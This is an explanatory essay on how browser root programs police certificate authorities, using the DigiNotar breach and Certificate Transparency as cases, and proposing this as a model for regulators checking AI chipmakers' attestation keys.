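# Certificate authority distrust on the web as a precedent for policing AI chipmakers' identity keys

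## How does a browser or a regulator decide whose signatures to trust?

A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that issues certificates to websites. A certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular name. Browsers such as Chrome, Firefox and Safari use certificates to check that a server belongs to the site whose address the user typed in. The makers of browsers and operating systems decide which CAs their software accepts. Since 2011 they have stopped accepting several, one after a break-in and others after years of careless issuing or because of doubts about the company behind the CA. Such a decision is called distrust.

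A regulator of artificial intelligence could end up in a similar position to a browser maker. Some AI chips hold a secret key of their own and can sign a report about which chip they are and what firmware they run. To rely on such reports, for instance when checking a company's account of the chips in its data centre, a regulator would have to trust the chipmaker's claim that the keys are in genuine chips. Could the regulator hold the chipmaker to account as browser makers have done with certificate authorities? That depends on how the older system works, which starts with a little arithmetic.

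### Keys and signatures

A key pair is two linked values that a computer generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. The owner uses the private key to compute a signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check that signature but cannot produce one.

Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, accepts two signature schemes for website certificates, RSA and ECDSA. RSA is easier to show. Its public key is a pair of numbers, *n* and *e*. The private key is a number *d*, which the owner picks so that raising a number to the power *d* and then to the power *e*, keeping only the remainder after division by *n*, gives the original number back. To sign a message, the owner computes a short fingerprint of it, called a hash (*h*), and then the signature *s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*. The person checking computes *s*^*e* mod *n* and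 compares the result with a hash of the message as it arrived. For example, if *n* = 33, *e* = 3, *d* = 7 and the hash is 4, the signature is 4^7 mod 33, which is 16. The signature is valid because 16^3 mod 33 is 4 again. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 times 11 can work out *d*, so Mozilla requires RSA keys of at least 2,048 bits. An *n* of that size has more than 600 digits, which makes factoring it impractical.

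A valid signature proves that whoever holds the private key signed that exact message. It doesn't show who the holder is, so a certificate is used to identify them.

### One website through the check

Suppose a town library runs a website at library.example. Its server generates a key pair, keeps the private key, and sends the public key to a CA with a request for a certificate. Mozilla requires the CA to verify that the applicant controls the name, using one of a fixed list of methods. In a common one, the CA gives the applicant a random string and checks whether it appears at an agreed place on the site. If it does, the CA writes and signs a certificate containing the name, the public key, and start and end dates.

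Each CA's hierarchy starts with a root certificate, signed with the CA's own root key, its most important key. The root key also signs intermediate certificates, whose keys sign the certificates for websites. Mozilla forbids CAs to issue certificates to customers directly from the root. The intermediate layer lets a CA keep the root key locked away and offline, and lets everybody stop trusting one compromised intermediate while still trusting the rest.

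When a reader opens the library's page, the server sends its own certificate and the intermediate one. The browser checks that the name in the library's certificate matches the address bar and that today's date falls within the certificate's dates. It uses the public key in the intermediate certificate to check the signature on the library's certificate, then uses the public key in the root certificate to check the signature on the intermediate. It may also check whether the CA has cancelled (revoked) the certificate and whether there is proof that the certificate was entered in a public log. Finally, the server has to sign fresh data from this connection with the library's private key. Anyone can copy a certificate, so only this last signature shows that the server is the library's.

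The chain of certificates ends at a root certificate, which has no certificate above it to check it against. The root carries its own signature, which anybody could have made. The browser accepts the root because it appears on a list that came with the software. If the root is missing from the list, the user sees a warning page instead of the website.

Unless someone has restricted it, every CA on the list can sign a certificate for any name. Even if the library picked the most careful CA, an impostor with a certificate from the most careless one will still pass the check. The library and its readers have no say in this, and only the people who write the list can do something about the careless CA.

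### Who writes the list

The list is called a root store, and the rules and staff behind it make up a root program. The four programs that matter most on the web are those of Mozilla, Google (for Chrome), Apple and Microsoft. Mozilla explains that building in the list lets software check a chain "without having to ask users for further permission or information". Version 3.1 of Mozilla's policy took effect on July 1, 2026. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) dates from February. Apple now keeps the authoritative text of its policy on the code-hosting site GitHub. None of the programs is meant to govern all certificates. Google's rules, for example, don't stop a company from running a private CA for its own intranet and installing the root on its own machines.

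An authority applies to join Mozilla's root store by filing a request, which Mozilla decides on through a public process, free of charge. The applicant must provide a report from an auditor who witnessed the generation of the root key, audits covering all the time since then, and a way for websites to get and renew certificates automatically. Since July 2026, the key must be no more than five years old when the authority applies. Mozilla can refuse a request without giving reasons. An authority that objects can appeal to the Firefox Technical Leadership Module Committee, which is also part of Mozilla. Wilson (2026), in *Mozilla News*, a briefing for a March meeting, listed thirty inclusion requests, of which twenty-five were still at the stages where the authority supplies its data and the program verifies it.

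Google also requires that an authority's certificates bring Chrome's users enough value to outweigh the risk of keeping them on the list. An authority shows this value mainly by issuing certificates that real websites use and Chrome encounters. Each root adds another key that could be stolen, and from September 2027 Google will keep at most two roots per owner, apart from those it is already phasing out and a few case-by-case exceptions. Google and Mozilla both stop accepting a root for websites about fifteen years after its key was generated, with a timetable for older roots, so even an authority with a spotless record has to apply again.

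The programs also try to control how authorities delegate their power. A root owner can sign an intermediate certificate for another organisation, which can then issue certificates for any name. Google forbids this without its express approval if the other organisation is not an authority in its store. In the spring, Apple (2026) included a similar rule for CAs operated by third parties in a draft of its policy.

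### Common rules and a common database

To avoid having four different rulebooks, the four programs rely on one shared document for much of the detail, the *Baseline Requirements* (2026). The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers vote on common standards, maintains it. The document covers how to check who controls a name, what a certificate must contain, and when and how fast an authority must revoke one. Version 2.2.9 is dated August 6, 2026, and the Forum released a further amendment, ballot SC105, on December 2.

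The introduction to the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* states that the requirements do not bind a certificate authority until the suppliers of software that relies on its certificates adopt and enforce them. The root programs do this by making compliance a condition of staying on their lists. Where Mozilla's own policy conflicts with the Baseline Requirements, Mozilla's policy takes precedence. However, Google says that no single organisation, including Google, can grant an exception to the Baseline Requirements, and Mozilla grants no exceptions to the revocation deadlines.

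The root programs also share the Common CA Database (CCADB), where each authority must enter its root and intermediate certificates, policy documents and audit reports. Under version 2.1 of the database's policy (CCADB, 2026), an authority has seven days to enter a new intermediate certificate, and the intermediate may not issue publicly trusted certificates until it has been entered. Because of this rule, a root program knows, in principle, every organisation that can sign for a website. Failing to disclose an intermediate is a breach regardless of how it has been used.

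### Who pays the auditor?

Mozilla requires every certificate authority in its store to obtain an audit at least once a year, under either WebTrust, whose practitioners enrol with the Canadian accountants' body CPA Canada, or the standards of the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). Google accepts ETSI audits at its discretion. Audits must run without gaps from the key's creation until the root certificate leaves the store. The auditor's statement must be in the Common CA Database within 92 days of the end of the audit period, and a program there checks it, including the format of the certificate fingerprints.

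Certificate authorities choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient, so the root programs have added several safeguards. The CCADB rules require a document showing the audit team's experience and the professional standards that oblige it to be independent, normally with the lead auditor's name. If an audit falls short, a root program can order a new one for the same period, from a different firm if necessary, at the authority's expense. Mozilla can also reject an auditor who has all the formal qualifications.

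The defences have evidently not satisfied Mozilla. It announced a new version of its policy in *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) (PKI is public key infrastructure, the system of keys and certificates), with the aim of letting outsiders understand how authorities design, run and assess their systems. The main addition is a Detailed Controls Report, compulsory for audit periods that begin on or after July 1, 2027, in which the auditor must describe the authority's controls, how they were tested, the evidence used and the results. The report can stay confidential, but the authority must give it to Mozilla within thirty days of a request and may not sign a contract with its auditor that would prevent this. For a relying party, the report is much more useful than a public letter because it shows what the auditor did and did not examine.

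Under the CCADB policy, a qualified audit opinion, in which the auditor reports a failing, is generally not enough by itself to remove an authority. This makes sense if root programs want honest audits, because an authority that expected to be removed over any finding would look for auditors who were unlikely to report problems.

### Incident reports

Between annual audits, the root programs depend on authorities to report their own failures in public, and on outsiders to report the ones that authorities miss or keep quiet about. CCADB's *Incident Reporting Guidelines* (2026) give an authority 72 hours from learning of an incident to post a first report on Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker, and 14 days from that first report to post a full one. The full report must cover how many certificates the problem affects, the timeline, the root causes and the planned repairs, with a due date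 for each repair. Anyone with credible evidence can file a report, and anyone can post questions under a report, which the authority must answer within seven days. Security-sensitive cases start out confidential, but a public report must follow once the danger is over.

Any breach of the rules counts, including breaches of the authority's own published practices, and most of the breaches found are minor. In D-Trust's *Delayed publication of audit attestation letters in the CCADB* (2026), the German authority reported that it had uploaded its audit letters on January 19, after the January 7 deadline, and listed the CCADB, Google, Apple and Mozilla rules it had broken. Let's Encrypt (2026), a non-profit authority, reported itself because its policy document lacked a sentence that Google had begun to require in June. IdenTrust filed *Full Incident Report for bug 2016585 was not published within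 14 days* because an earlier incident report was late.

Small cases are useful because a root program can't watch an authority's staff at work, but it can see how the authority behaves when something has gone slightly wrong. It can see whether the authority notices the problem itself, gives straight answers, and finds the cause or just patches the symptom. The CCADB guidelines state that the number of reports matters less than their quality. Over some years, the reports form a public record of each authority's candour, which a root program can draw on when something serious happens. This method only catches errors that leave a trace in a certificate or a document, and an authority that deliberately hides something will not file a report on it.

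### What a root program can do to an authority

The mildest measures are extra conditions. After an incident, Mozilla can demand a plan with milestones or additional audits before the next yearly one. Microsoft's *Program Requirements* allow it to object to a single certificate. The authority then has 24 hours to revoke the certificate or request an exception, and another 24 to revoke it if Microsoft refuses. A program can also limit the domain names for which it accepts an authority's certificates. Mozilla's *CA/Additional Trust Changes* records that Firefox accepts certificates from Kamu SM, the Turkish government's CA, only for names that end in .tr. A mistake by Kamu SM could still hurt Turkish websites, but not sites outside .tr.

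A distrust-after date is a cut-off that leaves old certificates valid and rejects new ones. Websites can keep using their existing certificates until they expire, which gives them time to find another supplier. The authority can no longer sell usable certificates to sites that want visitors on Firefox or Chrome. Mozilla checks the start date in the certificate, which a dishonest authority could backdate because it writes that date itself. Google uses a setting called SCTNotAfter, which checks the timestamp on the receipt from a public log, so a dishonest authority would also need the log's operator to lie.

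Google uses the same tool to enforce routine rules. Since June 15, 2026, it has barred hierarchies that mix website certificates with other kinds, and the cut-off falls 90 days after Google detects a breach. Firmaprofesional, a Spanish certificate authority, found that seven of its CA certificates broke this rule. It chose to let Chrome phase out the hierarchy, with a cut-off at the end of September, rather than ask for an exemption or submit a new root.

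If a problem is confined to one intermediate certificate, a root program can block that certificate and keep trusting the root. Mozilla does this with OneCRL, a list of revoked intermediates that it sends to copies of Firefox. Certificates issued under a blocked intermediate stop working, but the authority's other customers are unaffected.

Mozilla also reserves the right to remove or disable a root certificate at any time, for any reason, at its sole discretion, and promises to do so when an authority shows "ongoing or egregious practices" that break its policy. If it acts because of something the authority did, it publicises the fact. It can disable a root for websites but leave it enabled for email, or the other way round. Mozilla's *Remove or Disable a Root* also counts setting a distrust-after date as a way of disabling a root, so in practice the programs can withdraw trust in steps.

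Removing a root from the list has two weaknesses in an emergency. The removal may not reach users until their next software update, and the root can still have a valid chain through another root on the list, because authorities sometimes sign each other's keys (creating a cross-certificate). An emergency blocklist, which names the bad certificate itself, addresses both problems. The browser fetches the blocklist separately from the main software and rejects any certificate on it, even if the rest of the chain is valid. OneCRL is also used this way. Besides intermediates, it lists some high-profile website certificates that authorities should never have issued.

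A browser maker imposes each of these sanctions by changing its own software, without a fine or a court. The authority keeps its keys and can still sign certificates, but its signatures no longer have any effect on that browser's users.

### The same roles around a chip

For reports from hardware, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has worked out a set of roles. They are in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, also known as RFC 9334. A device, which the document calls the attester, produces evidence about itself. A verifier appraises the evidence against a policy and passes on the result. The relying party uses the result to decide whether to deal with the device. One of the IETF's examples is a bank's computer that refuses to do business with another system unless that system is known to be in a good state.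 The fourth role is that of the endorser, usually the manufacturer, who vouches for the device's keys. (The IETF gives the job of stating which firmware to expect a separate name, but the manufacturer normally does that too, and "endorser" will cover both here.)

Checking a chip works much like checking the library. Someone sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns an attestation, which is a report containing that number and fingerprints of the chip's firmware. The chip signs the report with a key that traces back to its device identity key, which is fixed in that particular chip. Like the fresh data in the web connection, the random number stops anyone from replaying an old report. The verifier checks the signature, follows a chain of certificates up to the manufacturer's root, as it can with Nvidia's recent data-centre chips, and compares the firmware fingerprints with those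 the manufacturer has published. The result then goes to the regulator.

| Role in the IETF's architecture | With AI chips | On the web |
|---|---|---|
| Attester (the device) | The chip, with its device identity key | The website's server, with its private key |
| Endorser | The chipmaker | The certificate authority |
| Verifier | The software or service that checks attestations | The certificate-checking code in the browser |
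| Relying party | The regulator | The browser, on its user's behalf |
| Verifier owner (sets the verifier's policy) | Whoever decides which chipmakers' roots count | The root program |

The comparison is less close in the lower rows than in the upper ones. A browser is both the verifier and the relying party, and its maker runs or chooses the root store. A regulator might use a verifier that someone else operates. If that operator were the chipmaker, the regulator would depend on it for both the signatures and their verification.

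The main mismatch, however, is in the second row. A certificate authority vouches for strangers, and its only stake in whether library.example really belongs to the library is its fee and its reputation. Mozilla requires it to use an independent source or a separate channel to verify what applicants tell it. It is not allowed to generate the key pair for a customer's website, so it should never have the private key. The customer also knows, independently of the CA, which certificates it requested. If a certificate for library.example turns up that the library never requested, the library can say so, and the CA has to explain itself.

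A chipmaker vouches for its own products. It designs the chip, arranges its manufacture, decides how the device identity key gets into it, writes the firmware whose fingerprints it publishes, and earns its money by selling the chip. The buyer can't contradict a false endorsement the way the library can contradict a false certificate, because the buyer didn't see the key go in either. The signature therefore gives a regulator only the chipmaker's word about its own product, and no other company can vouch for the chip instead.

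## What happened when DigiNotar was broken into?

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that began in 1998 as a collaboration between notaries. Its customers included Dutch ministries, lawyers and bailiffs. Browsers worldwide trusted its root certificate, so its servers could make a working certificate for any website. In July 2011 an intruder used those servers to make certificates for Google, Skype, the CIA and dozens of other names. The public found out on August 28, and a Dutch court declared the company bankrupt on September 20.

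The security company Fox-IT investigated the break-in, first for DigiNotar and then for the Dutch interior ministry as well. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011) reports the findings of the first week. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) gives the full account. Where the two disagree, the later report is more reliable.

### From a web server to the signing keys

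The intruder got in on June 17 through DigiNotar's public web servers, which ran outdated software, and then moved into the office network. On July 1, the intruder reached the part of the network that held the eight servers for issuing certificates. That part had no direct connection to the internet, so the intruder built tunnels through machines they already controlled. The tunnels let the intruder operate the issuing servers by remote desktop.

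DigiNotar kept its private keys in hardware security modules, devices that sign on request without releasing the key. To activate a key, an employee had to insert a smartcard and enter a PIN. The intruder could get certificates signed without stealing a key, by finding an active one and sending requests from a server whose requests the module accepted. Some keys were always active because the servers used them to sign routine lists of revoked certificates. The intruder's first attempts, on July 2, failed. On July 10, the intruder obtained a certificate for \*.google.com, where the asterisk stands for any Google subdomain. By July 20, there were at least 531 rogue certificates.

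### Six weeks of silence

DigiNotar had an automatic test that compared the certificates its servers issued with its office records. The test had stopped working, and when staff got it running again on July 19, it showed a mismatch. According to Prins, DigiNotar revoked 128 certificates at once, 129 more on July 21 and another 75 on July 27. That day, an outside security firm reported that the intruder had gained administrator rights on two of the issuing servers. On July 28, DigiNotar found that somebody in Iran had been checking the status of rogue certificates.

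DigiNotar told neither the browser makers nor the Dutch government about the break-in. The cabinet confirmed that the government had not been told in a letter of September 5 to the lower house of parliament, printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2011). The letter dates DigiNotar's discovery to June 19, a month earlier than Fox-IT's final report does. DigiNotar's staff believed they had contained the incident, according to Hoogstraaten and colleagues, but they had missed at least one certificate for \*.google.com.

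Large-scale use of that certificate began on August 4, sixteen days after DigiNotar's discovery. The attacker sent people trying to reach Google to a false site, most likely by planting wrong entries in the directory servers that turn website names into network addresses. Their browsers accepted the rogue certificate that the site presented. Anyone who logged in risked exposing their password, stored email and, through password resets, accounts on other services. Fox-IT counted 298,140 network addresses that had been exposed to the certificate, 95% of them in Iran. Most of the addresses in a sample of the rest belonged to machines that relay other people's traffic. The number of victims is less certain, because people can share an address or use several.

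Fox-IT could count the addresses because many browsers check with the issuing authority that a certificate is still valid. This check should have protected people, but DigiNotar had no record of the Google certificate, so its server replied "good" 654,313 times, which was the standard response for an unknown serial number.

### How a Gmail user exposed the attack

On August 28 a Gmail user in Iran wrote on a Google support forum that Chrome was blocking Google's site. The certificate would have passed the ordinary checks, but Chrome also had a built-in list of the keys to expect on Google's sites, a technique called pinning. DigiNotar's key wasn't on the list. Germany's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, GOVCERT.NL, which contacted DigiNotar on August 29. DigiNotar revoked the certificate that evening.

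The discovery owed a lot to luck. The attacker had picked the one company that made a browser with such a list, and a user had taken the warning seriously enough to post the certificate's details. An attack using the rogue certificates for Yahoo or Skype might have lasted much longer.

### Why the audits had not caught it

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, points out in *Operation Black Tulip* that an independent auditor had checked DigiNotar every year against an ETSI standard. Yet Prins found no antivirus software on the servers Fox-IT examined and no secure central log. All the issuing servers belonged to one Windows domain, a group of machines with shared administration, so a single username and password gave access to all of them, and the password was weak. The servers were in a room with a hand scanner and a PIN lock, but they were accessible from DigiNotar's management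 network.

After the bankruptcy, DigiNotar's trustee argued in the company's defence that the auditors had never objected to the single domain or the missing log. OPTA, the Dutch telecoms regulator, rejected this argument in its *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar* (2012), ruling that an auditor's failure to mention a weakness does not prove that the security meets the standard.

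A March 2012 letter from the interior minister helps explain the failure (Tweede Kamer, *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)*, 2012). The minister called for audits to look harder at the computers themselves, alongside the company's management systems. Auditors also reported only departures from the standard, so a supervisor couldn't tell what they had tested. Mozilla's new Detailed Controls Report addresses much the same problem.

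The government had made no checks of its own that might have caught what the auditor missed. *De zaak 'DigiNotar'*, a review of the government's conduct, found that every state body involved had relied on the auditor, which was accredited.

### A list that nobody could complete

Browser makers would have preferred to block only the rogue certificates, but DigiNotar couldn't produce a full list of them.

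An authority revokes a certificate by its serial number. DigiNotar's software logged the name on each new certificate without the serial number, and kept the serial numbers in a separate database without the names. Both were on the issuing servers, where the intruder had deleted records. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 531 log entries with obviously false names, but could find the certificates for only 333 of them, including the one that the Gmail user had posted. That left 198 names without serial numbers. They also found 236 serial numbers without certificates. Even if each of the 198 names belonged to one of these numbers, 38 numbers would be left over. Software errors or abandoned requests may account for some of them.

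The count of 531 also includes only certificates whose names stood out. A rogue certificate for an ordinary Dutch company would have looked legitimate. Browsers had queried DigiNotar's server about eight other serial numbers that Fox-IT couldn't match to any certificate, and Fox-IT thought it plausible that some came from smaller attacks.

On September 1, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar reversed the rule on its status server so that it returned "revoked" for every serial number missing from the company's records. This helped, but many browsers didn't query the server or gave no clear warning when the check failed. DigiNotar's software may also have allowed the intruder to copy a genuine certificate's name, serial number and dates into a new one with the intruder's key. The server would have reported both as valid. Rejecting only certificates issued after a cut-off date wasn't safe either, because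 the intruder could have backdated new ones.

That meant browser makers had to either reject every certificate from DigiNotar or accept an unknown number of forgeries. ENISA also concluded that removing the root was the only remedy. Browsers later began to require that certificates be recorded in public logs, which an intruder at one authority can't quietly edit.

### Concealment as a reason for removal

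Johnathan Nightingale, then Mozilla's director of Firefox engineering, wrote in *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* that the removal was complete and not a temporary suspension. He gave three reasons: DigiNotar had failed to notify Mozilla, nobody knew how far the breach went, and attackers were using the certificates. The failure to notify was especially galling because some of the certificates were for Mozilla's own Firefox add-ons site.

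Nightingale contrasted DigiNotar with Comodo, another authority, which had suffered a similar break-in earlier that year. Comodo reported its rogue certificates immediately, and Mozilla blocked them but continued to trust Comodo. The comparison supports a rule that honest victims get better treatment, but the two cases differ in other ways. Comodo could identify the bad certificates, and it had about a quarter of the world market. ENISA suggested that authorities of that size might be too big to fail. Browsers would probably have stopped trusting DigiNotar even if it had called Mozilla on July 19, because it had lost control of all eight servers and had no full list of the rogue certificates. But the call would have given browsers a chance to act before August 4.

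Concealing the break-in also gave Mozilla reason to doubt that DigiNotar would report the next one. Even if DigiNotar had replaced its servers and hired better administrators, Mozilla would still have had to depend on it for that report. Nightingale wrote that the failure to notify left Mozilla "deeply concerned" about protecting its users from future breaches. A regulator would likewise depend on a chipmaker to be open about its breaches.

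One reader objected to the removal in a comment under Mozilla's announcement, saying that Mozilla was acting as judge, jury and executioner and that DigiNotar's innocent customers were suffering for it. The reader wanted a competent authority to take temporary control of DigiNotar instead. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied that new management couldn't recall the forged certificates already in use, and that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Firefox. He was clearly right about the forged certificates. Innocent customers did suffer, though, and the largest of them was the Dutch state.

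### What the removal cost the Dutch state

DigiNotar also issued certificates for PKIoverheid, the Dutch government's certificate scheme, and these chained to a root belonging to the state. GOVCERT.NL judged that this part of DigiNotar's operation was separate from the rest and had not been compromised. At the government's request, Mozilla kept trusting these certificates in the first Firefox update. On August 31 an official said publicly that DigiD, the login for Dutch government services, was safe because the state's certificates came by a separate route. In October a member of parliament quoted this statement scornfully in the Tweede Kamer (2011).

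On September 2 Fox-IT reported that the intruder had also reached the server for government certificates. Fox-IT never found a forged government certificate, but it did find two unexplained serial numbers on that server. In its final report, it also identified an eight-hour gap in the log on July 2, presumably because the intruder had switched logging off. The interior minister, Piet Hein Donner, told the Tweede Kamer during question hour (*Vragenuur*, 2011) that even 2% uncertainty was enough to treat all the certificates as unreliable.

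On the night of September 2–3, the cabinet withdrew its trust in DigiNotar and, after talks with the parent company, VASCO, took over the running of its certificate systems. DigiNotar's board appointed a director to act for the state. The state wanted to withdraw the certificates in stages and watch for forgeries meanwhile, not to rescue the company. As the cabinet's letter of September 5 explains, ending them suddenly could have cut the automatic links between government computers. Donner kept government websites online for a similar reason, according to Security Management's *Geen zekerheid over veiligheid overheidssites*.

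Mozilla ended the exemption within days. Its second update also rejected DigiNotar's intermediate certificates in case another authority had cross-signed them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mozilla has distrust for DigiNotar certificates*. A second cabinet letter in *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2011) records that Microsoft released its update on September 6 but delayed it in the Netherlands until September 13 at the cabinet's request. The government wanted to keep its own services running, but the delay left Dutch Windows users less protected than people elsewhere for that week.

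The disruption was widespread but limited. Some municipalities had trouble with their online service counters. The bar association went back to paper for its exchanges with the courts, and a new computer system for taxis was delayed by about six months. The national crisis organisation spent two weeks on the affair, according to the Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie, the justice ministry's inspectorate. Fox-IT had to leave two machines unexamined because the tax and customs service couldn't do without them.

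OPTA supervised DigiNotar's certificates for legally binding electronic signatures, but no Dutch regulator supervised ordinary website certificates. On September 13 OPTA gave DigiNotar about 24 hours' notice that it was ending the company's registration. It allowed no time for repairs, because no repair could undo the intruder's access. Organisations of notaries and bailiffs went to court to keep their certificates until replacements arrived, and lost on September 27. DigiNotar, by then bankrupt, revoked its signature and government certificates the next day. It revoked most of its other public certificates on November 1, but the tax administration had taken extra precautions and kept using its DigiNotar certificates.

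DigiNotar had issued only some tens of thousands of certificates, so losing them mattered little to the web as a whole. But the Dutch government didn't know how many of its own certificates were in use, or where. Van der Meulen, a specialist in internet governance, argues in *DigiNotar* (2013) that the lack of a plan for limiting the damage helped turn a problem into a disaster. The minister's letter of March 2012 advised organisations to keep a spare certificate from another supplier. A website can do this fairly easily, because browsers accept certificates from many authorities and a site can switch between them without changing its name or server.

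## How does Certificate Transparency expose wrongly issued certificates?

The forged Google certificate existed for seven weeks before a user reported it. Google had no way of learning that DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, had signed a certificate for its name, and DigiNotar couldn't produce a full list of what its own servers had signed. Certificate Transparency (CT) addresses both problems with public logs of website certificates and a browser rule that rejects any certificate without proof of logging. Laurie, Langley and Kasper, all then at Google, set out the design in *Certificate Transparency* (2013).

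### From request to receipt

Suppose library.example asks its CA for a new certificate. After checking that the library controls the name, the CA writes and signs a draft, called a precertificate. It has the same contents as the final certificate, plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. The CA sends the precertificate to several logs, along with the certificates above it in the chain. To keep out spam, each log checks that the chain leads to a root on its own list. The log then stores the whole chain so that the CA can't later avoid blame.

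The log then returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which works as a receipt. The CA copies the receipts into the final certificate, signs it and delivers it to the library. Under the 2013 design, signing a draft commits the CA to issuing the certificate, so a wrongly issued draft counts as a wrongly issued certificate.

The receipt is the log operator's promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, called the maximum merge delay, which is typically up to 24 hours. Some newer logs have much shorter limits. *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th* (Valsorda, 2026) reports on one with a limit of 60 seconds.

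When a reader opens the library's page, the browser checks the signatures on the receipts. It already has the logs' public keys, so it doesn't need to contact the logs. If too few receipts are valid, the reader sees a warning page instead of the website.

Under this rule, DigiNotar's intruder would have had to submit the forged certificates to public logs, where Google could have found them, or browsers would have rejected them. Investigators could also have read the name and serial number of every usable forgery in the logs.

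### Eight certificates and three hashes

A log operator might want to delete an embarrassing entry. To make deletions detectable, the log arranges its certificates in a Merkle tree, which condenses any number of entries into one 32-byte hash. The tree uses SHA-256, a hash function for which nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same output.

Suppose a log holds eight certificates, whose hashes are A to H. The log hashes A and B together to get AB, then AB and CD together to get ABCD, and so on up to a single hash at the top:

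```
                root
           /            \
        ABCD            EFGH
       /    \          /    \
     AB      CD      EF      GH
    /  \    /  \    /  \    /  \
   A    B  C    D  E    F  G    H
```

The log's operator signs the top hash, along with the number of entries and the time. If anyone changes a certificate, the top hash changes too.

If the library's certificate is the third one, the log's operator can prove that it is in the tree by sending the three hashes D, AB and EFGH. The person checking computes C from the certificate, combines C with D to get CD, combines AB with CD to get ABCD, and combines that with EFGH. The result should equal the signed top hash. The operator would have to break SHA-256 to fake this proof for a certificate that isn't in the tree.

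Doubling the number of certificates adds only one hash to a proof, so the proof for a tree of *n* certificates has about log₂ *n* hashes. With a billion certificates, a proof has 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. ctlogs.dev's *Certificate Transparency Search* counts 127.4 billion entries across all public logs, active and archived. Even if one log held them all, a proof would have 37 hashes.

A consistency proof shows that the log has only added entries. Suppose someone saved the signed top hash when the log held six certificates, A to F. That hash combined the hash of ABCD with the hash of EF. The log now holds eight certificates, and it sends the hashes of ABCD, EF and GH. Combining the first two should give the old top hash. Combining EF with GH, and then ABCD with the result, should give the new one. If both match, the first six certificates are still there, unchanged and in the same order. If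 the operator had deleted C, at least one comparison would fail. For a billion entries, a consistency proof needs at most 31 hashes.

### Who recognises a false entry?

Programs called monitors read the logs. A monitor downloads each new signed top hash and the new entries, and checks that the hash matches the entries. Anyone can run a monitor, and commercial services run them for website owners and alert the owners when a certificate for their name appears.

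The alert doesn't show whether the certificate is false. A certificate for library.example from an unfamiliar CA could be part of an attack, or the library's web designer might have changed suppliers. The log operator can't tell which, and neither can the monitoring service unless the library has told it what to expect. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that detection depends on interested parties such as domain owners. Owners who never look at the alerts get little from the system, and those with poor records don't do much better. The Dutch government didn't know how many certificates it had in 2011, so it would have struggled to spot an extra one. A log of chip identities would also need somebody who could recognise a false entry.

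Logging doesn't stop a CA from issuing a false certificate either. The certificate works as soon as it has its receipts, and it can keep working until the domain's owner notices, the CA revokes it and browsers learn of the revocation. But the log preserves evidence, signed by the CA, of who issued what. Such evidence later counted against Symantec, a far larger authority than DigiNotar.

Some attacks leave no trace in the logs. A thief who copies the library's private key can impersonate the library with its genuine certificate, which is already in the log.

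Publishing every certificate also reveals the names of sites that owners may want to keep quiet. DigiCert, a large authority, used to leave certificates out of the logs for customers who asked, though browsers then showed a warning. It planned to log all new public website certificates from June 1, 2026. Two weeks later, according to Encryption Consulting's *What Certificate Transparency Is and Why It Matters*, Google's root program began requiring authorities to submit every draft certificate to at least one recognised log before issuing the final one.

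### Dishonest logs

A log operator can cheat by signing a receipt for a certificate and then leaving the certificate out of the log. If the operator is working with a corrupt CA, browsers accept the forgery while the library's monitor finds nothing. The operator can also create a split view by keeping two versions of the log, showing the one with the forgery to the victim and the other to everybody else. Each version is consistent with its own past, so someone who sees only one has no reason to suspect anything.

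Two signed top hashes that contradict each other prove a split view, because only the operator could have signed them. Laurie and colleagues therefore wanted browsers and monitors to compare the hashes they had received, a process called gossip, and expected both kinds of cheating to be "promptly and publicly detectable". This was too optimistic. Browsers have no practical way to contact each other, and the gossip proposal expired. No major browser asks a log for a proof of inclusion either, because that would take time and tell the log's operator which website the user was visiting.

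Chrome has a partial substitute called SCT auditing. Users who opt in send Google a random selection of the certificates and receipts their browsers encounter, and Google checks that the logs contain those certificates. If each participating browser reports a given certificate with probability *p*, the chance of detecting an attacker who uses forgeries against *n* of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 1 in 10,000. An attack on 300,000 participating browsers, roughly the number of network addresses exposed in the DigiNotar case, would almost certainly be detected. An attack on ten carefully chosen people would have a 0.1% chance of being detected. The method is therefore much better at exposing mass surveillance than targeted attacks.

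### Who gets the blame?

*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, September 2026) examines whether the evidence from CT always identifies the guilty party. It uses Tamarin, a program that searches a model of a protocol for attacks and can prove that none exist. The modelled attacker controls the network and can corrupt CAs, log operators and monitors, but can't break the cryptography. An attack succeeds if a browser accepts a certificate that the CA never checked with the real owner of the domain name. The system counts as accountable only if the evidence then identifies everyone who caused the attack by breaking the rules, and nobody who is innocent.

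Once somebody has the false certificate and knows that it is false, blaming an authority is easy. The certificate carries the signature of an intermediate. If the intermediate is in the Common CA Database, its holder is to blame. If it isn't, the blame falls on the root owner who signed it without disclosing it. The difficulty is in getting hold of the certificate, and Treitz found that this depends on who is honest:

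| System | Who has to be honest | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates without logs | An outsider who checks each certificate with the site's owner | Nobody can do this for every certificate |
| CT | The monitor and the log operators | A log hides the forgery from the monitor |
| CT with gossip | The monitor and the log operators | The monitor catches the log cheating but never sees the certificate |
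| CT with SCT auditing | The monitor | The monitor receives the forgery and ignores it |

SCT auditing does better than gossip because the browser sends the monitor both the certificate, signed by the authority, and the receipt, signed by the log. The monitor can then hold both signers to account. With gossip, the monitor gets only a top hash signed by the log. It can prove that the log cheated, but it can't tell whether any authority did, or whether the missing certificate was false.

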